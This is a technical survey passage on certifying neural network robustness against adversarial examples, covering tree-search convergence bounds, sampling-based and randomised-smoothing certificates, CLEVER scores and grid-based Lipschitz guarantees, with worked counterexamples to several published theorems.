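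This guarantee holds only in expectation. If half of all runs ended 0.2 too high and the other half 0.2 too low, the left-hand side would be zero although every run was wrong. Shah and colleagues therefore add a bound for single runs. Leaving aside the leaf error, the probability that the average at the root is too high by z/√n or more is at most β/z^ξ, for some constants β and ξ. The same bound applies to averages that are too low. To be 99.9 per cent sure that the average was within 0.01 of the truth, a user would need a number for β, but the theorem establishes only that a suitable β exists.

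The other parameters also become extreme in deep trees. At the fastest rate, the tuning parameter α shrinks by a factor of slightly more than four with each level up the tree, and it must exceed 2 at the top. A tree with 20 levels therefore needs an α above 6 × 10¹¹ at the bottom. Fixed leaf values can satisfy this requirement because they never fluctuate, but nobody would choose such a setting in practice.

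### What the rate leaves out

The notation O(1/√n) hides a constant that may be very large. An earlier version of the paper, *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019), gives the bound for a single node in detail. For a node with K moves, rewards between −R and R, and a gap Δ between the best move and the second best, the main term is at least

2R(K − 1)(2/Δ)² / √n.

With 1,000 moves, R = 1 and a gap of 0.01, the error bound does not fall below 0.01 until n reaches about 6 × 10¹⁹. The true error may be much smaller long before then, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

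The bound also requires a unique best move, and robustness games usually violate that condition. Changing pixel A and then pixel B produces the same image as changing B and then A, so two opening moves can be equally good. In the two-input network with step 0.4, both x₁ and x₂ are best first choices, because either can lead to (0.8, 0.8). The gap between the best and second-best first choices is zero, which makes the bound infinite. A tie probably does little harm to the search, since either choice is right, but the theorem as proved does not cover it.

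Chang criticizes the convergence rate itself. He treats each complete plan of play as one arm of a single large bandit and applies UCB1 without building a tree. Each plan has a fixed average reward, so the original bandit theorem applies and the expected error shrinks as ln n / n. This crude method eventually beats the repaired tree search, and it does not need a unique best plan.

UCB1's bound can take a long time to fall below the tree search's, because its constant grows with the number of plans. Chang plots an example with two moves per step, 15 steps and gap terms of 0.1. After n simulations, the leading terms of his two bounds are 327,680 ln n / n for UCB1 and 300/√n for the tree search. UCB1's term becomes smaller only when n reaches about 480 million.

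The faster rate does not help with verification, because Chang's theorem applies only once n is at least the number of plans. By then UCB1 has tried every plan once, which in a deterministic game means it has already searched the whole tree.

Chang argues that theory has not yet explained why UCT works well in practice, but he does not recommend UCB1 over tree search. He accepts that UCT very probably converges, since its bonus makes it try every move infinitely often, and says he objects to the rate of convergence.

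These rates all describe an average over every iteration, including those that try bad moves. The search may already have stored the nearest adversarial example while this average is still far from its limit, and the rates do not show when this happens.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends the polynomial bonus to harder planning problems. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) covers moves with random outcomes. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, 2025) also allows a continuous range of moves, and replaces the ordinary average with a power mean, which gives more weight to the better results.

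*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner that tries to avoid bad outcomes instead of optimising the average. The error bound for a single node contains the factor e^(2bR), where R is the bound on the cost and b measures the aversion to risk. If R is 1, increasing b from 1 to 5 raises this factor from about 7 to about 22,000.

In *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, Kong and Indelman (2026) consider a planner that cannot observe the world's state directly, such as a robot with noisy sensors. They note that the standard tree search for such problems previously had only an asymptotic guarantee, which is too weak for safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving.

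| Result | Setting | Kind of promise | Rate | Main constant or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | moves with fixed outcomes | in expectation, with a polynomial limit for single runs | 1/√n | gap between the best and second-best moves |
| Chang, UCB1 on whole plans | fixed or random outcomes | in expectation | ln n / n | number of plans |
| Dam | continuous moves, random outcomes | in expectation | n^(−ζ), with ζ below 1/2 | smooth rewards |
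| Santos and colleagues, single node | risk-averse choice | in expectation, with a polynomial limit for single runs | 1/√n | e^(2bR) and the gap |
| Kong and Indelman, discrete case | hidden state | polynomial limit for single runs | 1/√n at best | depth, gap and the rarest possible observation |

These extensions add little for robustness games, where each change to an image has one known result, because the theorem for moves with fixed outcomes already covers that case, apart from ties. The newer results have the same main limitation as that theorem, because their constants depend on quantities, such as the gap, that a user could learn only by solving the problem.

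### A tree built to mislead the search

Coquelin and Munos showed in 2007 how slow the search can be before its long-run rate takes effect. Their example, the D-chain, is a tree of depth D in which the search can either continue or leave at each step. Leaving at step i gives a reward of 1 − i/D, and continuing to the end gives 1. With D = 25, leaving gives 0.96 at the first step, 0.92 at the second and 0 at the last, so the route to the best reward looks worse with every step until the last one.

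The analysis is simplest for the bonus √(√t / s), which has the form Shah and colleagues later used, but without their constants. Let m(k) be the number of visits to the node k steps along the chain before the trial that first reaches the reward of 1. On that trial the search continues at every node, so at each node the average plus bonus must be at least as large for continuing as for leaving.

Leaving just before node k pays 1 − k/D. Every reward that the search has found beyond node k is at most 1 − (k + 1)/D. The average for continuing is therefore worse by at least 1/D, and its bonus has to make up the difference:

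√(√m(k − 1) / m(k)) ≥ 1/D, and so m(k − 1) ≥ (m(k)/D²)².

Each node needs at least n²/D⁴ visits, where n is the number of visits to the next node. This repeated squaring makes the number of trials grow doubly exponentially with depth, but only once n exceeds D⁴, because below that n²/D⁴ is smaller than n.

Coquelin and Munos overlooked this in their original proof. They started at the bottom of the chain with two visits and added up the powers of D as 1 + 2 + 3 + ..., but repeated squaring gives 1 + 2 + 4 + .... With the correct sum, their lower bound is less than one trial, so it proves nothing.

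Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, fixed the proof with a second inequality. If continuing has the lower average and still wins, it must have the larger bonus, and therefore fewer visits than leaving. Each node then has at least twice as many visits as the next one. Starting from one visit at the bottom, the numbers double at every level until they pass 2D⁴, and from there the squaring takes over. The number of trials before the search first reaches the reward of 1 is at least

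2^(2^k), where k is D − 2 − 4 log₂ D, rounded down.

Similar results have been proved for standard UCT and for AlphaZero's selection rule, assuming that AlphaZero's network gives both moves equal probability. The result for standard UCT is even worse, a tower of exponentials that gets taller as the depth increases.

The numerical examples in their draft do not match its formulas. The table compares these examples with the values the formulas give and with the approximate size of an exhaustive search.

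| Selection rule | Depth | Trials stated in the draft | Trials from the formula | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCT with bonus √(√t / s) | 25 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁶ | 2²⁵ |
| UCT with bonus √(√t / s) | 32 | none | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2³² |
| AlphaZero's rule, constant c = 2 | 20 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2²⁰ |
| Standard UCT | 16 | e^(e²⁵) | e³² | 2¹⁶ |

At depth 25, the formula gives a loose lower bound of 65,536 trials, fewer than the 34 million steps of an exhaustive search. Applying the two inequalities one level at a time raises the bound to 2.8 × 10¹² trials, about 85,000 times as many as an exhaustive search. The draft's conclusion that tree search can be much slower than exhaustive search therefore holds even at depth 25, though by a far smaller factor than the one in the draft. At depth 32, the formula gives about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ trials, compared with about 4.3 billion steps for exhaustive search.

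The search finds a reward of 1 − 1/D almost immediately, but finds nothing better in the rest of those trials, which would take longer than any computer could run.

This does not contradict the 1/√n rate, which describes what happens as n grows for a fixed tree. The constant in front of the rate can grow arbitrarily fast with the tree's depth. Coquelin and Munos make the same distinction for standard UCT, whose regret grows only logarithmically in the long run but can be enormous in what they call the transitory phase.

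They also proposed a safer rule, with a much larger bonus near the root. Its guarantee has explicit constants and holds with any probability the user chooses, but the main constant grows as about 2.41 to the power of the depth of the tree. For a binary tree of depth 20 with rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1, with 99 per cent confidence, only after about 1.3 × 10²⁰ trials. The tree has only about a million leaves, so if each leaf always returns the same reward, a program could check them all.

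### Ways out of the trap

Orseau and Munos concede that their lower bounds do not apply to a search that never visits a finished leaf twice. In their version of the D-chain, each exit leads to a single leaf, so a search that closed each leaf after one visit would find the reward of 1 within 26 trials at depth 25. In the 2007 version, each exit leads to a whole subtree of equally good leaves, and closing them one by one could take up to as long as an exhaustive search. To keep the bounds, Orseau and Munos suggest assuming an infinite tree with no final leaves.

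Robustness games are deterministic, so a search can safely close finished branches. The four-step search of Wu and colleagues, as described earlier, has no step for this. Adding one would also let the program detect when it had searched the whole of a finite tree. Only then could it report the nearest adversarial grid input as a proved result.

Drawing children at random can also shorten the wait. If the child that continues the chain is drawn with probability at least 1/3 at every node, each trial has a chance of at least 3⁻³² of reaching the end of a 32-step chain. The expected wait is then at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ trials, which is very long but far less than 2¹⁰²⁴. The proportional rule of Wu and colleagues behaves roughly like this when a node has two children. With 1,000 similar children per node, however, the chance of following one particular route for 20 moves is about 1 in 1000²⁰,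 which is no better than searching the whole tree.

Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, favour a different guarantee, a limit on the number of nodes a search visits before it finds a solution. Levin tree search uses a policy, which assigns a probability to each move. If a solution lies d moves deep and the probabilities of the moves leading to it multiply to π, the search finds it within 1 + d/π visits. With a policy that gives each correct move a probability of 1/2, the search finds a solution 20 moves deep within about 21 million visits. With one that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 moves, it may need up to about 20 × 1000²⁰. The bound applies to finding one particular node, which is what an attack needs, but nobody can calculate it in advance without knowing π.

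Nobody appears to have measured how often robustness games contain traps like the D-chain, but milder versions are plausible. Suppose the nearest adversarial example requires ten particular pixel changes, and any nine of them leave the decision unchanged. The margin has no effect in the image game until the decision changes, so nine correct changes look no better than nine useless ones, and random play from there will usually end further from the original image. A more distant adversarial example that is easier to find elsewhere in the image could then receive most of the visits. The D-chain rules out a general guarantee of fast progress for UCT and its close relatives, but it gives no estimate of how long a search on a real image would take.

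## What a finite run of sampling can certify

On a real image the search cannot cover the whole tree, so a user has to decide when to stop. Wicker and colleagues propose a rule called 1/ε-convergence, which stops the program after 1/ε consecutive iterations without finding a closer adversarial example. They set ε to 0.1 or 0.05, so the search ended after 10 or 20 iterations without improvement.

This ε sets only how long the program waits. Although ε often stands for an error in mathematics, a value of 0.05 here does not mean that the answer lies within 0.05 of the true one.

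Wicker and colleagues plot the search on two handwritten digits as evidence of convergence. On both, the best distance settled at two changed pixels in fewer than 50 iterations. They also plot the average distance over the last ten iterations, which moves towards the best distance. But when an iteration finds no adversarial example, the search records the best earlier distance again, so ten failures in a row make the average equal the best distance, whether or not a closer example exists. They state that they confirmed both results as optimal. An exhaustive check takes little computation for these digits, because the images have 784 pixels and setting a single pixel to either extreme gives only 1,568 images to test.

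### The chance of a miss

Let p be the probability that one rollout hits an adversarial example closer than the best so far. If the rollouts are independent, the probability that n of them all miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, the chance that an iteration improves the result, is 0.01, a program that waits 20 iterations for an improvement will stop too early 82 per cent of the time. To keep that risk below 5 per cent, p would have to be at least 0.14, or about one iteration in seven.

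In the real search, each iteration runs a rollout from every new child, and earlier results influence later choices. If the chance of a hit never exceeds p, whatever happened before, the chance of missing n times is still at least (1 − p)ⁿ. But nobody knows p, and a user who knew that it was above zero would already know that a closer adversarial example exists.

In the two-input network at radius 0.75, about 0.44 per cent of the square is adversarial, so 20 uniform samples all miss the adversarial region with probability 0.91. A user would need 673 samples for a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit.

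For a radius r slightly above 0.7, the adversarial share of the square is (1 − 0.7/r)². At r = 0.71 this share is about 1 in 5,000, and a 95 per cent chance of sampling an adversarial point requires 15,100 samples. At r = 0.701 the same chance requires about 1.5 million. Sampling is therefore weakest near the maximum safe radius, where a precise answer matters most.

### Corners in many dimensions

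More inputs make the problem far worse. To see how fast, keep only the first of the two ReLUs and extend it to d inputs:

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d − (0.7d − 1)).

For d = 2, the number subtracted inside the ReLU is 0.4, as before. The margin reaches zero where the inputs sum to 0.7d. Under L∞, the nearest such point has every coordinate equal to 0.7, so the maximum safe radius is 0.7 for every d. In the ball of radius 0.75, the adversarial examples fill one corner, which takes up a fraction (d/30)^d / d! of the ball's volume for up to 30 inputs.

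| Inputs | Adversarial share of the ball | Uniform samples for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 450 | 1,350 |
| 3 | 1 in 6,000 | 18,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 930,000 | 2.8 million |
| 10 | 1 in 210 billion | 640 billion |
| 20 | 1 in 8 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10²² |

A computer that tested a million samples per second would need about a week for ten inputs and 770 million years for twenty. Even the small digit images have 784 inputs. The failure is also well beyond borderline, since the margin at the tip of the corner is −0.5 with ten inputs.

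Sampling only extreme values can do much better. If each coordinate is set at random to 0.75 or −0.75, one draw in 1,024 on average hits the corner of the ten-input network. The rollouts of Wicker and colleagues are similar, because their experiments set pixels to the top or bottom of their range. This would be a disadvantage on a network whose adversarial examples lie between the extremes. So p depends on both the network and the sampler, and a user who chooses the sampler still does not know where the network's adversarial examples lie.

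### When finding nothing means safe

Wicker and colleagues claim a theoretical guarantee that "the network is safe when the algorithm cannot find adversarial examples". They concede that running the algorithm to the end may be impractical and offer 1/ε-convergence as an alternative, but the guarantee does not apply to that alternative.

Their supporting theorem states that no adversarial grid input is closer than the distance the algorithm returns. They define this distance as the result of a run with fixed stopping conditions, so the theorem as written applies to a run of any length. The earlier three-iteration example contradicts it, because after one iteration the search had found (1.2, 0) at distance 1.2, although the grid also contained (0.8, 0.8) at distance 0.8. The proof shows that every grid input can be reached by some play, so it supports the theorem only for a search that has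 tried every input.

The 2017 program may never find some adversarial examples, however long it runs. After a set time, it makes the best child the new root and continues from there. In the experiments, no later move could restore a changed pixel to an intermediate value, so once the program had committed to changing a mid-grey pixel, it could no longer find any adversarial example that left that pixel unchanged.

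Even a complete search tests only the grid inputs. For the two-input network with step 0.4, the square of radius 0.75 contains nine grid inputs, all with a margin of at least 0.6. A complete search would correctly find no adversarial examples among these nine, but the corners of the square do contain some. Extending the result from the grid to the whole ball requires a limit on how much the network's output can change between grid inputs.

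### What clean samples establish

A run without failures still supports a weaker statement. Let q be the share of the ball that is adversarial. If q is larger than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n, then n uniform samples will all be clean less than 5 per cent of the time. After n clean samples, a user can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 3/n of the ball is adversarial.

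If 100 random samples are all classified correctly, the upper limit on the unsafe share of the region is 2.95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In the two-input network at radius 0.75, the true share is 0.44 per cent, which is within the limit, but the square is still unsafe because it contains some misclassified points. A million clean samples lower the limit to three in a million. But a colour picture from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions, and an L∞ radius of 8/255 allows up to 17 values for each, or up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures in all. With that many pictures, a limit of three in a million still allows about 10³⁷⁷⁴ of them to be unsafe.

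The 95 per cent means that the procedure produces a false limit in at most one run in twenty, not that the network has a 95 per cent probability of being safe. The limit is useful if the changes are random and follow the same distribution as the samples, as with some kinds of sensor noise. It is of little use against an attacker, who will search for failures and needs to find only one.

The difference between "nearly all" and "all" also matters in training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes classes of problems in which a learner that is allowed to fail on an arbitrarily small share of perturbations needs no more data than ordinary learning, while robustness to every perturbation can require an arbitrarily large amount. *BaB-prob* (2025) offers an alternative to sampling by applying branch and bound to probabilistic verification.

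### Sampled ranges in place of guaranteed ones

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) brings this kind of guarantee into bound propagation. A sound verifier computes a range for each neuron certain to contain its value for every input in the ball. These ranges are often much too wide, and the excess builds up from layer to layer. The paper's method replaces the ranges with the smallest and largest values seen in random samples, then bounds the output as usual. At a stated confidence of at least 99 per cent, the paper reports radii up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case verifiers.

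In the ten-input network, this can lead to a wrong verdict. The network's ReLU switches on for only one input in 3.6 million in the ball of radius 0.75, so 97 per cent of runs of 100,000 samples include no such input. The method then treats the ReLU as permanently off, computes a margin of 1 everywhere and reports the network as robust, although the margin falls to −0.5 in the corner. The method's guarantee still holds, because it covers nearly all of the ball rather than every point.

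Because a limit on the share of exceptions does not limit their size, Marzari and colleagues add bounds from extreme-value theory, which estimates how far the true maximum lies beyond the largest value in a sample. These estimates generally assume that the unseen tail of a distribution continues the pattern of the visible part, but a network's outputs in a rarely sampled region may not follow that pattern.

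Their sample-size formula also has a flaw. To cover a share R of the ball with confidence ψ, they require

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ) / ln R

samples. For 99 per cent coverage and 95 per cent confidence this comes to 299. The formula is correct for a single limit, such as the largest value, but they apply it to a range with two ends. With one sample the smallest and largest values are the same, so the range is a single point, yet the formula gives 50 per cent confidence that it covers half the ball. The standard calculation for two ends requires 473 samples, and with 299 the confidence is only 80 per cent.

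That is easy to fix. The number of neurons raises the sample count more, because all the ranges must hold at once. By the paper's formula, a network with 1,000 neurons needs about 11.5 million samples per neuron to give 99 per cent confidence that at most 0.1 per cent of the points in the ball put any neuron outside its range.

### A certificate for the smoothed classifier

Randomised smoothing uses samples to certify every input in a ball, but it changes the classifier to do so. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) starts from any base classifier and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often under this noise.

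Suppose the most common class has probability at least p_A, and every other class has probability at most p_B. The smoothed classifier then returns the same class throughout an L2 ball of radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.64.

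For two classes, the proof uses the base classifier whose probability of returning the original class falls most when an attacker shifts the input by a distance δ. This classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. Its probability of returning the original class falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and stays above one half as long as δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For every other base classifier with the same p_A, the probability after the shift is at least as high, so the result does not depend on the network's structure.

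Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues use sampling. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common class, then 100,000 more to compute a lower bound on its probability, with at most an α = 0.001 chance of error. On ImageNet photographs, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified at radius 0.5 for 49 per cent of the test images. A change of that size could alter a single pixel value by half its range. Each certificate took 110 seconds.

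The certified radius grows slowly with the number of samples. If all n samples agree, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), so 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that returns the same class everywhere. A larger σ raises this limit, but the extra noise makes the classifier less accurate.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier. Suppose that a base classifier with two inputs is wrong only inside a disc of radius 0.01, centred 0.05 from the original input. Its nearest adversarial example is 0.04 away. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves the input into the disc about once in 5,000 draws, so p_A is about 0.9998 and the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 1.77. A user who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base classifier is still vulnerable to the adversarial example at distance 0.04.

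A deployed smoothed classifier has to sample for every prediction, and it abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet it abstained on 12 per cent of inputs with 100 samples and on 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can also cause more abstentions by moving inputs towards a tied vote.

### Estimating the radius with CLEVER

Weng and colleagues compute the CLEVER score from gradients of the original network, sampled at points in a ball. They use extreme-value theory to estimate the largest gradient norm in the ball, then divide the margin by this estimate and cap the result at the ball's radius.

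Goodfellow built his counterexample by adding a staircase layer to hide the gradients, but one ordinary ReLU can have the same effect. The ten-input network's slopes add up to 10 where its ReLU is on and are zero elsewhere, so the exact Lipschitz certificate is 1/10. In 97 per cent of runs of 100,000 samples from the ball of radius 0.75, every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER then gives its highest possible score, 0.75, which is above the maximum safe radius of 0.7 and 7.5 times the certificate it was meant to estimate.

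Goodfellow's wider objection is that CLEVER cannot detect such failures. Computers round every number, so any function that changes at all changes in small jumps, and rounding can also turn a small gradient into zero. When CLEVER gives a good score, a user cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score uses the network's raw outputs, before they are converted into probabilities, and so avoids one common source of vanishing gradients. It also argues that a large number of random samples will probably escape any region where gradients are masked, and it treats layers without a usable gradient as a separate problem. Using the raw outputs is a real improvement. The sampling argument depends on the same unknown p as every other random search, because samples are likely to escape the masked region only if enough of the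 ball lies outside it.

### Probability over inputs, runs and environments

A confidence figure such as "99.9 per cent" is hard to interpret unless its author states what varies. In randomised smoothing, the input is fixed and the random noise varies. If a user certifies the same image repeatedly, at most one run in 1,000 will return a radius that is too large. A correct certificate covers every perturbation within its radius. After n clean samples, by contrast, the user has 95 per cent confidence, over the random draw of samples, that at most a fraction 3/n of the inputs in the ball are adversarial.

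Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, also average over future inputs. They replace most of the sampling in randomised smoothing with a test that takes little computation, such as whether the network's highest score is above a threshold. They set the threshold using unlabelled images drawn from the same source as future ones. The guarantee limits how often the test approves an input whose classification an attacker has changed. To allow for the attack, they apply the smoothing bound to this limit. In their simplest variant, with σ = 0.5 and radius 0.14, keeping the rate to 5 per cent under attack requires keeping it to 2.7 per cent on noisy versions of the unlabelled images.

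On ImageNet, ordinary smoothing certified 70 per cent of images at this radius, running the network 2,000 times per image. The faster test approved 56 per cent with 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the class. Zargarbashi and colleagues report an error rate of 2.29 per cent, within the 5 per cent limit.

That limit is an average over all inputs, approved or not. If the test approves 56 per cent of inputs, up to 9 per cent of the approvals could be wrong without exceeding the limit. The test could also be wrong about every input in a class that makes up 5 per cent of the total. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the guarantee does not hold for any particular input or class, and that a single unlucky set of calibration images can push the error rate above the limit. The guarantee may suit a service that handles many low-risk requests, but a user cannot use it to determine whether one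 particular decision is safe.

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, calculate a probability without sampling inputs. They study networks that choose manoeuvres to prevent collisions between aircraft whose motion is partly random. They divide the possible situations into cells and use a sound verifier to find every action the network might choose in each cell. For each possible outcome of an action, they assume the worst cell it could lead to. This gives an upper limit on the chance of a collision, provided the model of aircraft motion is correct. Where the verifier finds several possible actions in a cell, they split the cell and check the parts, which tightens the limit.

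## Exact search of a finite grid of inputs

Wu and colleagues reduce the ball to a finite grid of inputs, which makes exhaustive search possible. They search the grid deterministically and use Lipschitz constants to account for the inputs between grid points.

### From the ball to the grid

A grid input differs from the original by a whole number of steps of size τ in every coordinate. Let n be the number of inputs to the network, and let distance be measured in the L_k norm, where k is 1, 2 or ∞. The grid inputs are the corners of small cubes with side τ. The point farthest from every corner is the centre of a cube, half a step away in each coordinate, so no point is farther from the nearest grid input than

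½ · n^(1/k) · τ.

This distance is the covering radius. Under L∞, the factor n^(1/k) is 1, so the covering radius is half a step whatever the size of the network. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the radius is 14 steps under L2 and 392 steps under L1.

The distance to the nearest adversarial grid input, called the grid optimum, is an upper bound on the maximum safe radius. It can exceed that radius because a closer adversarial example may lie between grid inputs. To limit the error, Wu and colleagues require every grid input to have a margin large enough to guarantee that the inputs around it are classified the same way.

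Let m(u) be the margin at a grid input u, calculated for whichever class the network assigns to u, even if that class differs from the original one. Let ħ_a be the Lipschitz constant of the score for class a. If the network assigns u to class a, the condition is

m(u) ≥ ½ · n^(1/k) · τ · (ħ_a + ħ_b) for every other class b.

This is the one-point Lipschitz certificate, applied at u instead of at the original input. At distance r from u, the score for a falls by at most ħ_a·r and the score for b rises by at most ħ_b·r. The class therefore stays the same up to a distance of m(u)/(ħ_a + ħ_b) from u, and the condition makes this distance at least the covering radius.

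By the theorem, if every grid input in the ball meets the condition, the grid optimum is within one covering radius of the maximum safe radius. The proof uses the nearest adversarial example and a grid input within one covering radius of it. Under the condition, both points have the same class, so the grid input is adversarial too. By the triangle inequality, it is at most one covering radius farther from the original input than the nearest adversarial example is.

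The proof has a small gap at the edge of the ball because it uses only the grid inputs inside the ball. In the earlier example with step 0.4 and radius 0.75, the regions around the outermost grid inputs reach only 0.6, so they miss the adversarial corners. Adding the grid inputs up to one covering radius beyond the ball closes the gap.

An earlier theorem by Wicker and colleagues has two more serious faults. It requires τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ, where ħ is the network's Lipschitz constant and ℓ is the smallest difference in confidence between any two inputs of different classes. But two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together, and in a Lipschitz network their confidences are then almost equal. So ℓ is zero over a continuous input space, and no positive step τ meets the requirement. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images, but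 the positive number this gives is not a valid limit.

The other fault is that the L1 balls of radius τ/2 that their theorem places around the grid inputs do not cover the space. In two dimensions the balls cover half the plane, and in n dimensions they cover only 1/n! of the space, which is about one part in 3.6 million for ten dimensions. Wicker and colleagues note that another norm could replace L1 if its balls cover the region, as the L∞ balls do apart from the gap at the edge. The later condition corrects both faults by using the margin at each grid input and the full covering radius.

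### Testing the margin condition

A short calculation from the definitions, not a published result, shows that the later condition has its own problem. Suppose two neighbouring grid inputs u and v differ by one step in one coordinate, so their distance is τ in every norm, and the network assigns u to class a and v to class b.

The margin at u is at most the score for a minus the score for b there, and the margin at v is at most the score for b minus the score for a. Adding the two gives

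m(u) + m(v) ≤ (fall in a's score from u to v) + (rise in b's score from u to v) ≤ (ħ_a + ħ_b) · τ.

The condition asks each of these margins to be at least ½·n^(1/k)·τ·(ħ_a + ħ_b), so it asks their sum to be at least

n^(1/k) · (ħ_a + ħ_b) · τ.

With two or more inputs, n^(1/k) is greater than 1 under L1 and L2, so the two requirements contradict each other. Under L∞, or with a single input, both can hold only with exact equality. Both scores must then change at their maximum rates from u to v, and the decision boundary must be exactly halfway between u and v.

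Every grid that contains an adversarial example contains two neighbours with different classes. We can return from the adversarial input to the original by changing one coordinate by one grid step at a time. No step increases the distance from the original, so the route stays inside the ball. The classes at its two ends differ, so the class must change between two neighbours along the route.

The theorem gives a good estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example when its condition holds. Apart from the case of equality, the condition fails whenever the grid contains an adversarial example. The theorem can still help to certify a ball as safe, but it cannot certify that an adversarial example found on the grid is close to the nearest one.

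Part of the problem is that the condition also restricts the margins of adversarial grid inputs, while the proof requires only that no correctly classified grid input has an adversarial example within one covering radius. Wu and colleagues call a grid input a misclassification aggregator if it is already misclassified or has no adversarial example within that radius.

This weaker requirement can hold under L∞, where the covering radius is half a step and a neighbour is a whole step away. Under L2 with four or more inputs, or L1 with two or more, the covering radius is at least a whole step. A correctly classified grid input with an adversarial neighbour then has an adversarial example within that radius, so the weaker requirement fails too. Dropping the unnecessary half of the condition therefore lets the theorem apply to images only under L∞.

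The calculation uses the definitions in the March 2019 version of the paper. Huang gives the same condition, again for all grid inputs. Wu and colleagues still write in the abstract of the 2020 journal version that "the error is bounded" under Lipschitz continuity. Wu (2020) likewise states in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* that the upper and lower bounds converge to the optimal value.

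### A good estimate without a guarantee

As a practical example of the failure, suppose the two-input network gives one class a constant score of 1 and the other a score equal to the sum of the two ReLUs. Under L∞, the scores have Lipschitz constants of 0 and 2, and their sum, 2, is the exact Lipschitz constant of the margin. With step τ, the condition therefore requires a margin of at least τ at every grid input.

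At τ = 0.25, the nearest adversarial grid inputs are (0.75, 0.75) and its mirror image (0.75, −0.75). The first is misclassified with a margin of 0.1, and its neighbour (0.75, 0.5) is correctly classified with a margin of 0.15, both below the required 0.25. The weaker requirement also fails, because (0.825, 0.575) is only 0.075 away from (0.75, 0.5) and has margin zero. The grid optimum of 0.75 is still only 0.05 above the maximum safe radius of 0.7, and this gap is well below the covering radius of 0.125.

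Other step sizes give different errors:

| Step τ | A nearest adversarial grid input | Grid optimum | Error | Covering radius | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.125 | no |
| 0.35 | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.175 | no |
| 0.4 | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | no |
| 0.6 | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | no |

At a step of 0.6, the error is larger than the covering radius, so the theorem's conclusion is false. The input (0.6, 0.6) still has a positive margin, and the next grid inputs outward are at distance 1.2. The theorem doesn't help a user tell this grid from the three good ones, because its condition fails on all four.

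### Certifying with the correctly classified inputs

Even if the condition fails, each correctly classified grid input u has a ball of radius m(u)/(ħ_a + ħ_b) around it that contains no adversarial example. If such balls cover a region, that region is safe regardless of the network's outputs elsewhere on the grid.

On the two-input network with step 0.25, 25 grid inputs have coordinates of at most 0.5 in absolute value. Their smallest margin is 0.4, at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), so each is the center of a certified L∞ ball of radius at least 0.2. Every point in the open square of radius 0.7 is less than 0.2 away from one of these inputs, so the whole square is safe. The certified radius is therefore 0.7, which is exact.

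The single evaluation at the origin certified only 0.5. Getting exactly 0.7 is partly luck, because the margin falls as fast as the constant allows from (0.5, 0.5) to the corner at (0.7, 0.7), so the last certificate has no slack. On most networks some slack would remain, and a finer grid would reduce it.

Wicker and colleagues suggest shrinking τ until the search either finds an adversarial grid input or satisfies a condition for safety. With covering balls as the condition, this procedure is sound. It also finishes in most cases. Let L be the sum of the two Lipschitz constants, taken for the worst competing class, and let g_min be the smallest margin anywhere in the ball. If g_min is positive, any step smaller than

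g_min / (n^(1/k) · L)

is small enough. This is because the grid inputs needed to cover the ball then have margins large enough for their balls to overlap. If the ball contains an adversarial region with some interior, a fine enough grid will sooner or later include a point in it. The procedure can run for ever only in borderline cases, such as when the margin touches zero at a single point that every grid misses.

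Nobody knows g_min in advance, so the user cannot predict how fine the grid must be, but can check after each round whether the balls cover the region. No such check exists for the constants in the convergence theorems for tree search.

Another way to handle the failed condition avoids Lipschitz constants altogether. Digital images are already on a grid, since a standard greyscale image stores each pixel as one of 256 values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and τ is 1/255, every such image is a grid input. The space between grid inputs then no longer matters, and an exhaustive search gives the exact maximum safe radius for stored images.

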